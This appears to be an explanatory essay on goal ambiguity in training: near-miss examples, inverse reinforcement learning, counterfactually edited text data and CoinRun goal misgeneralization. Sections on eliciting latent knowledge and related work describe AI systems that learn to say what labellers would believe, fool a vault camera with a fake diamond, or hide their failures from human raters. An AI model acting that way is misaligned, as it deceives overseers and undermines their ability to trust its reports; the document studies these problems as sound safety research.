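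Now suppose the learner knows that the teacher is trying to help. A teacher with only the left square in mind could have labelled the left and middle squares, or the middle and right squares. Either pair would have settled the answer, while the pair that the teacher actually used leaves two possibilities. With α = 1, this teacher would therefore choose the three pairs in the ratio 1 : 1 : ½, which gives the observed pair a probability of 1/5. A teacher with the left and middle squares in mind has no pair that settles the answer. Each of the three truthful pairs leaves two possibilities, so the observed pair has a probability of 1/3. The learner's belief in the longer answer becomes

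(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/5) = 5/8, or 62.5%.

If the teacher anticipates this inference and the learner allows for that, the figure rises to 69%. Another round raises it to 74%, and further rounds bring it closer to certainty. Although nobody has labelled the middle square, the learner has concluded that the right square is a near miss, just outside the boundary, because a teacher with the shorter answer in mind would probably have chosen a more informative pair.

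Goldman and Kearns's teaching model deliberately excludes this kind of information. Shafto and colleagues note that a learner who has to find a rectangle, in a two-dimensional version of the game, needs six well-placed points to be certain. Goldman and Kearns's formula for boxes gives the same number in two dimensions. A learner who trusts the teacher can make a strong guess from two points.

People behave roughly as the model predicts. When 18 students taught rectangles by choosing points, they placed nearly all of their negative examples close to the boundary. Other students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles whose edges lay near the negative examples, while students who picked the points themselves did not. The model also predicts that learners who see one positive and one negative example will put the positive example near a corner, but learners who hadn't first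 practised teaching did not do this.

Shafto and colleagues more cleanly isolated the effect of learners' beliefs about how examples are chosen. They showed 84 people three lines of different lengths as examples of a category and asked which other lines belonged to it. They told some people that a teacher had chosen the lines and others that the lines were a random sample, and varied this story independently of how they had actually obtained the lines. People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines drew tighter limits around the category, regardless of how the researchers had obtained them.

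This inference is only as reliable as the learner's belief that someone chose the examples deliberately. If someone had picked the two squares in the game at random, the learner would be wrong to grow more confident in the longer answer.

### What a network does not infer from the same pairs

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the strengths of a network's connections to reduce its error on the training examples. Each adjustment depends on the examples and their labels, so a near miss that a trainer constructed deliberately has the same effect as an identical one that turned up by accident. The trainer's choices affect the network only by determining which examples it receives, how often and in what order.

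Shafto and colleagues make a similar point about neural network models of human learning, which usually specify how connections change but not where the data came from. They see no obvious way to add knowledge about the teacher to such models. Some other learning programs can include this knowledge. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied how people teach text patterns by giving strings that match or don't match, and found that helpful examples come in clusters of related strings. It then showed how to make an existing learning algorithm use these clusters, which standard training doesn't do.

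The students in these experiments also saw the cases side by side, and some were told to look for similarities. A network may not get that help. In ordinary training, each example contributes separately to the error, so the network doesn't have to compare the two halves of a near-miss pair unless the trainer designs the training to require it. Schwartz and Bransford's students also needed an explanation. The closest counterpart in AI training is a written reason for the label.

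In the game with three squares, a network trained only on the labels for the left and right squares can reach zero error with either of the two remaining answers, so its inductive bias determines how it classifies the middle square. A trainer who wants a particular answer has to label that square too.

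## Can labelled examples ever single out one goal?

The trainer in the coin game could single out one goal because the list of goals was short and every label was correct. But some goals a real system could learn refer to the person labelling the examples, and that person's labels can't rule those goals out.

### Which ambiguity matters

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's goal from its behaviour. The learner watches an agent that acts as well as it can and looks for a reward function that would explain its behaviour. A reward function here assigns a number to each state the agent can reach. Infinitely many reward functions usually fit the behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) divide this ambiguity into two kinds in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

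They call the harmless kind representational. It arises when two reward functions recommend the same behaviour in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which we get by subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. In general, an agent with reward R behaves like one with αR + c, for any positive α and any constant c, so it doesn't matter which version a system has learned.

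The other kind is experimental, because a further experiment can resolve it. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Square x may be the only rewarding square, or square y may also carry a smaller reward, which the agent collects only when y lies on a shortest path to x. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour in this maze. In a different maze, where x is 11 steps away and y is only four, the agent goes to y, so y must be rewarding too.

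Labelled examples have the same two kinds of ambiguity. If we rescale every score and the cut-off for "acceptable" together, each case keeps its label, so near misses can't remove representational ambiguity, and they don't need to. They can remove experimental ambiguity if they come from a case that distinguishes the candidate goals, as the failure without the coin did.

An experimenter with complete control over the environment can remove all the experimental ambiguity using few environments. Amin and Singh's method first has the agent choose between pairs of states. Each environment can test many pairs at once, halving the candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. The method then has the agent choose between staying in another state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds to measure that state's value. The number of environments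 grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 20 environments are enough.

Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic. An experimenter who can build only some environments can at best try all the ones they can build, and any ambiguity left after that is permanent. The method also requires a full list of the states that could matter and an agent that pursues its goal without mistakes. People who label examples make mistakes, and a full list would have to include their beliefs.

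### The labeller's approval as a goal

Suppose the trainer labels episodes of the coin game by watching a video, and an enemy sometimes blocks the view of the coin. A network could learn "touch the coin" or "do what the trainer would mark acceptable".

| What happened | What the trainer believes | Label | Goals that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent touched the coin | It touched the coin | acceptable | both |
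| The agent missed the coin | It missed the coin | unacceptable | both |
| The agent missed the coin | It touched the coin | acceptable | approval only |
| The agent touched the coin | It missed the coin | unacceptable | approval only |

The approval goal fits every label because it amounts to predicting the label. The intended goal, "touch the coin", fits only the labels the trainer gets right. So no pair labelled by this trainer can rule out the approval goal, however little the two cases differ. The system could ask the trainer whenever the two goals conflict, but it would get the same wrong answer.

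This assumes that the network can predict the trainer's mistakes, for example because they happen whenever an enemy blocks the view. If the trainer occasionally presses the wrong button at random, the resulting label contradicts both goals. Near misses could make predictable mistakes more common, because two cases that differ in one small respect are easy to confuse.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem in which this rival goal is central. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan, and people judge the predicted video. Some plans would replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the fake internally, although people can't see it. The developers therefore train an additional part of the network, the reporter,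 to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can label answers only in cases simple enough for people to judge.

Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that training could produce. A "direct translator" puts into words where the AI's own model places the diamond. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both answer every simple question correctly, but only the direct translator reports the fake. A predictable mistake in the labels would favour the human simulator, because it would copy the mistake. Even without labelling mistakes, both reporters have the same training error, and Christiano and colleagues don't know which one gradient descent would find.

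*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) finds a similar problem in systems that learn from human comparisons. If people see only part of what happens and the training method ignores this, the policy that scores highest is the one whose results look best to them. In one example, an agent hides its failures. The problem disappears if people know the agent's policy and draw the right conclusions from it, because they can then allow for what the agent is hiding.

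### When correct labels leave two goals

The vault example suggests that correct labels may not be enough. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a theorem. Let U be the objective that training rewards and Ũ a different objective. A training environment is ambiguous between them if

Opt(U, σ) = Opt(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S

Here S is the set of distributions of situations used in training, and Opt(U, σ) is the set of policies that score highest on U under distribution σ. The two objectives have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training, which Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity.

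Suppose that in some new situation, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly on U. Their lemma states that if training may produce any agent that acts optimally in training, it may produce one that pursues Ũ in the new situation. To prove this, consider an agent that always does what is best for Ũ. In training, this is also best for U, so training could produce this agent. In the new situation, it does very badly on U.

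The lemma rests on three assumptions:

- The agent acts perfectly in training.
- The two objectives recommend exactly the same policies there, not merely similar ones.
- Training is indifferent between all agents that act perfectly, in the sense that its developers can't rule any of them out.

The conclusion is also limited, since it tells us that training may produce the wrong agent but not how likely this is.

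A near miss can make the second assumption false for an ordinary proxy goal such as "go to the right end", but this remedy fails for the approval goal. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from an engineer. If the engineer is right about every piece of code in training but would miss some subtle bugs elsewhere, the labels fit both "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say". The developers could add code with bugs that the engineer misses, but its labels would then be wrong. Another of the paper's theorems shows that if the labeller makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that acts perfectly in training gives the labeller's answer instead of an honest one.

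The paper's abstract claims that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem for correct labels is narrower because it assumes indifferent training. It would not apply to a training process with a strong enough inductive bias toward honest agents, even if nobody looked inside the network.

### What does an imperfect labeller want?

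Even if the learner treats labelling as behaviour and looks for the goal behind it, allowing for mistakes, more than one goal can explain the labels. In the coin game, one explanation is that the labeller wants the agent to touch the coin but misjudges some videos. Another is that the labeller wants videos in which the agent appears to touch the coin, and never makes a mistake. Both explain every label, and the second is, if anything, simpler because it doesn't have to describe the mistakes.

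Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for any agent whose rationality is unknown. They explain an agent's behaviour with a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases and limitations. The explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's observed policy.

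Many such pairs fit any given policy. The agent might want nothing and act as it does regardless of reward. It might want to do exactly what it does, and succeed every time. Reversing both halves of a sensible explanation also gives one that fits. For example, a chess player who wins most games might want to lose but be extremely bad at it.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the agent's complete policy, so more observation doesn't help. For a trainer, this means that even labelling every possible case would not settle which labels were mistakes. Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity is different, because further environments can resolve it when the agent acts optimally.

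Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the extreme or reversed ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, the extreme explanations are about as short as the shortest one that fits. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds very little length, since the program only needs two minus signs.

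They further argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the extreme ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This part of the argument is less convincing, because if human behaviour does come from goals and biases, a program that describes them might also be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, however long it is. Even then, the reversed explanation would be almost as short.

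Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't derive these from behaviour alone. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless, because people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes and so must already share such assumptions. In the coin game, a trainer could stipulate that a label is a mistake if they would withdraw it after watching the episode from a second camera. This assumption gives the learner a reason, missing from the original labels, to prefer "touch the coin" over "look good on the first camera".

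### Would training favour the intended goal?

Training favours some networks that fit the data over others, and this inductive bias might favour the intended goal. Christiano and colleagues argue that a human simulator has to model how people reason about everything in the video, whereas a direct translator only has to model how the AI represents the things people ask about. The direct translator could therefore be simpler, and training that penalizes complexity might produce it.

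Christiano and colleagues counter that the direct translator's advantage may disappear as AI systems improve. The human simulator has to model people, who stay the same, but the direct translator has to connect human concepts to the AI's model of the world, which may become much larger. If the AI represents a room as individual atoms, even counting the people in it requires a complicated translation. Penalizing slow reporters might work better, because a direct translator can reuse conclusions the AI has already reached. They find a possible counterexample to this too, but regard the question as open.

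Mistakes in the labels make the required bias much stronger. Suppose a learner considers a goal twice as plausible for every bit by which its description is shorter, and it can keep the intended goal only by treating 1% of the labels as random slips. If the approval goal predicts all the labels, including the wrong ones, each label favours it on average by

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits.

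To remain preferred, the intended goal must be about 81 bits simpler than a competing goal after 1,000 labels, and about 8,100 bits simpler after 100,000. Networks don't follow this rule exactly, but it shows why more labels from the same person can make the intended goal less likely to be learned.

If the labels contain no predictable mistakes, even a slight bias toward the intended goal could be enough for the model to learn it. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if a direct translator needs only 10,000 examples, training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They suggest penalizing an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, and using another AI to point out what they may have missed. A trainer with near-miss pairs could similarly leave doubtful cases unlabelled. This keeps wrong labels from counting against the intended goal, but it doesn't rule out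 the approval goal.

Developers can also examine a network's internal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could still usually recover the right answer, and the best ones learned from contrast pairs. This shows that a model can retain the correct answer while giving a wrong one. However, the researchers deliberately created the errors and knew the correct answers, so it is less clear how well the method would work where no one can check the answers.

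### Can better-informed labellers help?

The table for the coin game changes if the labeller knows more than someone watching the video. The game's memory records whether the agent touched the coin, so a trainer can use it to label episodes where an enemy blocks the view. A near-miss pair could then consist of two almost identical videos, with the agent touching the coin in only one of them. The correct labels would rule out the goal "do what a viewer would mark acceptable" and keep "touch the coin".

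Christiano and colleagues consider a similar approach for the vault. A person operates the vault, tries to fool others watching the video, and then labels the result. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator uses number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will be fooled. The operator's label is correct, so it counts against a reporter that imitates this observer.

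But the labels don't rule out a reporter that imitates a more careful observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. People could use AI assistants to learn more, but the rival goal would then be to say what people with these assistants would believe. Each improvement leaves fewer situations in which the approval goal and the intended goal differ. They become the same only if the labellers are right in every situation that matters.

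Comparing similar cases can help even when nobody knows the right label. Christiano and colleagues imagine two nearly identical situations in which someone tampers with the camera, but the video shows it in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one. A person who sees both answers might find this suspicious, because such a small difference shouldn't change whether the tampering happened. However, a reporter could learn to give consistent false answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, but they think a good consistency check might make honesty easier for the reporter than cheating.

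### Is a limited set of situations enough?

A designer may not need to single out one goal. If a system will only ever face a limited set of situations, and two goals lead to the same behaviour in all of them, it makes no practical difference which one the system learns. The trainer then only has to make sure that the system behaves well in those situations.

This works for small problems such as the coin game, where a trainer can check every episode. With 20 features instead of four, there are more than a million episodes, and the trainer has to rely on the network to generalize from some of them to the rest. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) is more ambitious and tries to infer, from several tasks, a reward function that also applies to new ones.

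The set of situations must also stay limited after training. In the vault example, the labelled cases come from a weak AI whose plans people can follow. A stronger AI searches through many more plans and picks the one whose predicted video looks best. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would fool the labeller and look better than any honest plan. An AI that considers 100 random plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. An AI that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one and choose it, even if the labeller judges nearly all plans correctly.

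This problem doesn't usually arise in image classification, because a classifier's answers have little influence on which pictures it receives next. Its designers can also often check the labels in other ways. Near misses are therefore well suited to image classification, although a classifier can still rely on the wrong feature.

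## Do minimally edited examples make classifiers ignore spurious features?

The largest body of direct tests comes from text classifiers. Since about 2020, researchers have had people edit thousands of texts just enough to change the correct label, then trained networks on the results. They call these texts counterfactually augmented data, because each edited text shows what the original might have looked like with a different label.

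### Reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) paid online workers to make positive IMDb film reviews negative and negative ones positive, while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. A revision took about five minutes. One worker changed the description of a scene from "worst ever" to "wildest ever" and the film's rating from 3 stars to 8.

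The workers usually left the genre alone. This matters because simple classifiers trained on the original reviews treated the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review. Suppose 70 of 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative. Their edited versions still contain the word, but 70 of them are positive. Half of the 200 reviews are then negative, so the word alone no longer predicts the label. The same is true of every other word the workers leave in place, even if nobody suspected it of misleading the classifier, so the workers only have to know what makes a review positive.

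Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on originals, edits or both. The table gives the accuracy of two of them: a support vector machine (SVM), which here weighs individual words, and BERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of other text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original tests | SVM, edited tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
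| 1,700 edits | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The last two rows use equal amounts of data. When edits replaced half of the originals, each classifier lost less than two points on original reviews. On edited reviews, the SVM gained 33 points and BERT gained nine.

The same pool of workers wrote the edits for training and testing, so a classifier could do well partly by learning their habits. Other kinds of text provide a better test. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews after training on the mixture of originals and edits, and 80.0% after training on the same amount of data from originals alone. Kaushik and colleagues tested five classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and training on the mixture gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

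A network might also learn one rule for original reviews and another for edited ones. BERT distinguished the two with 77.3% accuracy, so it had some of the information needed to do this. But the gains on Amazon and Yelp reviews, which contain no edited text, suggest that the network learned something more general.

A follow-up, *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), tested whether people had picked out the right words. Replacing the words that people had identified as decisive with random ones lowered an SVM's accuracy on Yelp reviews by about 29 points. Replacing the other words instead raised it by 1.5 points, but lowered accuracy on film reviews by about 10 points.

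### Contrast sets

Minimal edits can also be used to test models. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test examples from ten datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every version right, including the original.

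Accuracy fell on all ten datasets. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy dropped from 93.8% to 84.2%, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. People scored about the same on original and edited reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews weren't simply harder.

The most striking result came from a program that analyses grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". Changing that phrase to "with great urgency" makes it belong to "demanded". The program was consistent on only 17.3% of sets of sentences edited like this, although it had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark. It seems to have learned which of the two words a "with" phrase usually belongs to, and mostly ignored the rest of the phrase.

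Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A contrast set can show that a model's rule is wrong near an example, but not that the rule is right, because nobody can write and label every possible variation. The same limit applies to testing an agent for a proxy goal.

### The gain disappears on another task

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Many classifiers do well by relying on words in the hypothesis such as "nobody", which usually signals a contradiction. Trained on 8,300 examples, BERT scored 64.6% on pairs with an edited premise if those examples included edits, and 44.6% if they didn't.

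*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) used the same edits but tested on MNLI, a dataset drawn from ten kinds of writing. The training examples came from SNLI, which is based on photo captions. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did no better after training on 8,300 examples that included edits than after training on 8,300 ordinary ones. It did better with either set than with only the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited.

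On one test, the network trained with edits did worse than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test added the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the answer. The edited data was also less varied, with only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary data.

### How incomplete edits can backfire

Joshi and He (2021) explain the mixed results with a simple model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, relevant features that vary randomly around a mean of yμᵣ, and spurious features that vary randomly around a mean of yμₛ. Both kinds of feature predict the label in training, so a linear classifier fitted by least squares gives weight to both.

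Now suppose that an editor moves all the relevant features to the average of the opposite class, flips the label and leaves the spurious features alone. In the original examples, the spurious features multiplied by the label average μₛ. In the edited ones they average −μₛ, because the label has changed sign and the features haven't. Over the combined data the average is

½μₛ + ½(−μₛ) = 0.

The spurious features no longer help predict the label, and the fitted classifier, which gives them no weight, is the one the designer wanted.

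This result depends on the editor changing every relevant feature. If the editor changes only some of them, the others stay the same when the label flips, so their association with the label cancels too and the classifier ignores them as if they were spurious. In one of Joshi and He's examples, the premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier trained on such pairs may learn to compare only the verbs and then miss the error in a hypothesis that says "three children".

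The learner in the coin game avoided this problem because it kept every list of requirements that fit the examples, so a near miss without the coin wasn't evidence against "clear the enemies". In a classifier that relies on associations, the same near miss weakens the link between clearing the enemies and success, because the enemies are gone in both the success and the failure. If a trainer wants the coin collected and the enemies cleared but corrects only the missing coins, the corrections could make the classifier give less weight to clearing the enemies.

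Whether incomplete edits are worse than none depends on how much they leave out. Joshi and He set the noise variance and the lengths of μᵣ and μₛ to 1. Let m be the squared length of the part of μᵣ that the editor changes, so that m = 1 means a complete edit. They measure error as the average squared difference from the ideal classifier's output, in a setting where the spurious features are no longer informative. They put the threshold at

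m < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767,

below which incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits. The definitions in their model actually imply a lower threshold. The error is 1/6 without edits and (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)) with incomplete ones, so the edits do harm only if m < ½. At m = 0.6, for example, they reduce the error from 0.167 to 0.125. The main conclusion survives: correct labels and perfectly minimal edits can still make a classifier worse.

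### Tests with one kind of edit

Joshi and He then sorted Kaushik and colleagues' inference edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The columns show accuracy on three types of test edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
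| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions helped with insertions but lowered accuracy on word replacements from 75.2% to 67.8%. Training on phrase replacements did less damage, probably because they cover a wider range of changes.

Narrow edits sometimes helped. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, training that included word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. Accuracy on changes to numbers and quantities rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. The training data had only 683 edits among 9,427 examples, and the many ordinary examples may have kept the network from neglecting other features.

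Accuracy on MNLI also rose when Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the number of inference examples fixed. Edits added without controlling their variety beat ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. The effect also depended on the network. On MNLI, BERT scored about the same with edits as without (60.2% and 59.7%), while the stronger RoBERTa did worse with them (70.0% and 73.8%).

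The edits also strengthened an existing bias. "No" was among the words that workers most often inserted to turn a hypothesis that followed from the premise into a contradiction. Contradictions therefore made up an even larger share of the hypotheses containing a negation. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. The cancellation in Joshi and He's model only protects against features that editors leave alone, so it doesn't prevent biases that come from the editors' habits, such as inserting "no".

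### Does the edit have to be minimal?

If minimal edits lack variety, larger ones might work better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used the language model GPT-2 to write new sentences with the opposite sentiment that still mentioned the main things in the original, such as "film" and "source material". It compared these looser edits with the workers' minimal edits and with two automatic methods that change only a few words. Each method added 2,203 edits to the same 8,173 original sentences.

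| Added edits | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 77.9% | 94.7% |
| Automatic minimal edits (two methods) | 90.0%, 91.0% | 77.0%, 77.6% | 93.2%, 94.2% |
| Looser edits (two versions) | 91.8%, 91.9% | 78.9%, 78.7% | 94.9%, 94.8% |
| Workers' minimal edits | 91.9% | 80.3% | 94.5% |

The looser edits beat the automatic minimal ones on all three test sets. They did slightly better than the workers' edits on Yelp, equally well on Amazon and worse on Twitter.

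The automatic minimal edits often failed to change the sentiment and so had the wrong label. The looser edits succeeded more often, but when Howard and colleagues checked a sample, only about half of those from one version had changed the sentiment. Some of the looser edits' advantage may therefore come from better labels rather than from edit size.

Still, among the looser edits, those closer to the original gave better results on Amazon and Twitter, and dropping the requirement to keep the original's subject matter made results worse. Howard and colleagues conclude that the best distance lies between a minimal edit and an unrelated example. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) found a similar trade-off in medical images. When few images had labels, edited images looked more realistic but varied less than images generated from scratch, and the more varied images led to better classifiers.

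### Edits by newer language models

Language models can now write minimal edits cheaply, which makes it easier to combine them with varied positive examples. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to change the words that determine the label, while a separate step hides words that seem irrelevant and keeps the label. Training then moves the network's internal representation of an original closer to that of its label-preserving variant and further from that of its label-flipping edit. The network therefore has to compare the two examples in a pair, which ordinary training doesn't require.

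The results depended heavily on the task. The table shows average accuracy over six sentiment tests, and accuracy on edited sentences when classifying statements as sexist or not. "Random changes" are edits that preserve the label, such as swapping in synonyms or deleting words.

| Method | Sentiment, average | Sexism, edited sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.2% | 49.2% |
| Random changes | 91.5% | 37.7% |
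| Human label-flipping edits | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| SALAD | 93.1% | 88.5% |

For sentiment, random changes alone worked slightly better than human near misses. For sexism, random changes made the classifier less accurate on sentences where a small edit changes the answer, while human near misses nearly doubled its accuracy on them. A network can learn what to ignore from variation that keeps the label, but not which small changes matter. SALAD, which combines the two kinds of example, did well on both tasks, but it also uses a different training procedure, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the combination.

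Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used gpt-5-mini to edit premises while keeping each hypothesis fixed. Every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" had been a contradiction, but only half were in the edited test set. Training a small network on about 14,600 originals with their edits raised its consistency on pairs from 63.5% to 81.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary examples from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data kept that accuracy at 88.4%, with the same consistency. But the same procedure generated the training and test edits, so the network may partly have learned how gpt-5-mini edits.

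Current language models pass some tests that smaller classifiers fail. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether models can tell misogynistic posts in mixed Hindi and English from posts that only quote or condemn such language. A leading language model got every example right, whereas small classifiers were consistent on at most 82% of the pairs. However, in *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), edits to logic problems barely changed overall accuracy but flipped individual answers on a hard set of problems, even for larger reasoning models.

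### Which spurious features does a network use?

A spurious feature in the training data may not affect a particular network. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but this alone doesn't show that a classifier relies on the word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses varied positives to test for such reliance. A language model removes the cue while keeping the correct label, and the researchers check whether the classifier's prediction changes. Of ten candidate cues, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. The difference must come from the networks' inductive biases, including what they had learned before this training.

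A developer can also cancel a spurious feature's effect without changing the network. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, consider cases such as guessing a person's occupation from a biography, where gender may mislead the model. A second model rewrites the biography for each gender, and the method averages the classifier's predictions. Under their assumptions, the prediction for a version with gender s is

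log-odds(s) = log-odds from the relevant content + λ(s),

where λ(s) depends only on how gender and occupation went together in training. Averaging over both versions gives the same answer whichever gender the original mentioned. In tests on six language models, the method often came close to the accuracy of models trained on balanced data.

This method requires someone to know which feature is misleading. The network also still uses gender when it processes each version, so it treats men and women differently even though the combined system treats them alike. Good behaviour on edited pairs is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned, unless we also know how the system produces that behaviour.

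### From features to goals

Relying on the word "horror" to judge a review resembles pursuing a proxy goal, because the correct labels fit two explanations and the network learned the wrong one. The film-review experiments show that near misses can change which explanation a network relies on, and that this change can carry over to new kinds of text. But a classifier labels one text at a time, whereas an agent makes a series of choices that build on each other.

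This makes a partial improvement harder to interpret in an agent than in a classifier. If a classifier gives "horror" only a tenth of its former weight, the word will mainly change how it classifies borderline reviews. But a similarly weakened preference for the right end of the level could still decide a whole episode, because the agent might turn right at the one junction where the coin lies to the left and never come back.

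Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the remaining errors have a common cause. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of edited reviews may fail on sarcasm, or it may still be relying on genre. Only reliance on genre resembles goal misgeneralization. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change only the suspected feature, as Ravuru and Srivastava do. For an agent, this means changing the situation and observing a whole sequence of actions.

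## How many distinguishing cases does a game-playing agent need?

The coin game we used to count goals simplifies a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, and varied how many training levels had the coin away from its usual place.

### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues normally trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agents still handled the enemies and obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

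The 100,000 training levels differed in terrain and enemies, which helped the agents play well on new levels, but the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, or about 2,000, the agents missed it far less often. Placing it at random in more levels reduced the failures further.

A level with a moved coin can provide both kinds of evidence that the learner in our counting example needed. If the agent runs to the end without touching the coin, it gets no reward, so the episode is much like the near miss. If it touches the coin on the way, it gets the full reward without reaching the end, so the episode works as a varied positive.

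An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues treated the coin as invisible to estimate how often such an agent would miss it. Agents that never saw a moved coin in training missed it less often than this, so they weren't entirely indifferent to it.

### Two proxy goals in one agent

These agents had two parts, which learned different proxy goals. The "critic" estimates how much more reward the agent will get, and the "actor" chooses actions and learns from those estimates.

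Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's behaviour fits the goal "move right" rather than "get to the wall", which fits the critic's estimates.

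A trainer may therefore have more than one wrong goal to find and correct. A coin in the middle of the level separates both proxy goals from the intended one, but a case that targets only one proxy might leave the other in place. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the right values.

### Why training can tolerate a rare mistake

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how an agent can keep a proxy goal even when some training levels penalize it. The paper calls a level distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal is not best for the intended goal, and non-distinguishing otherwise.

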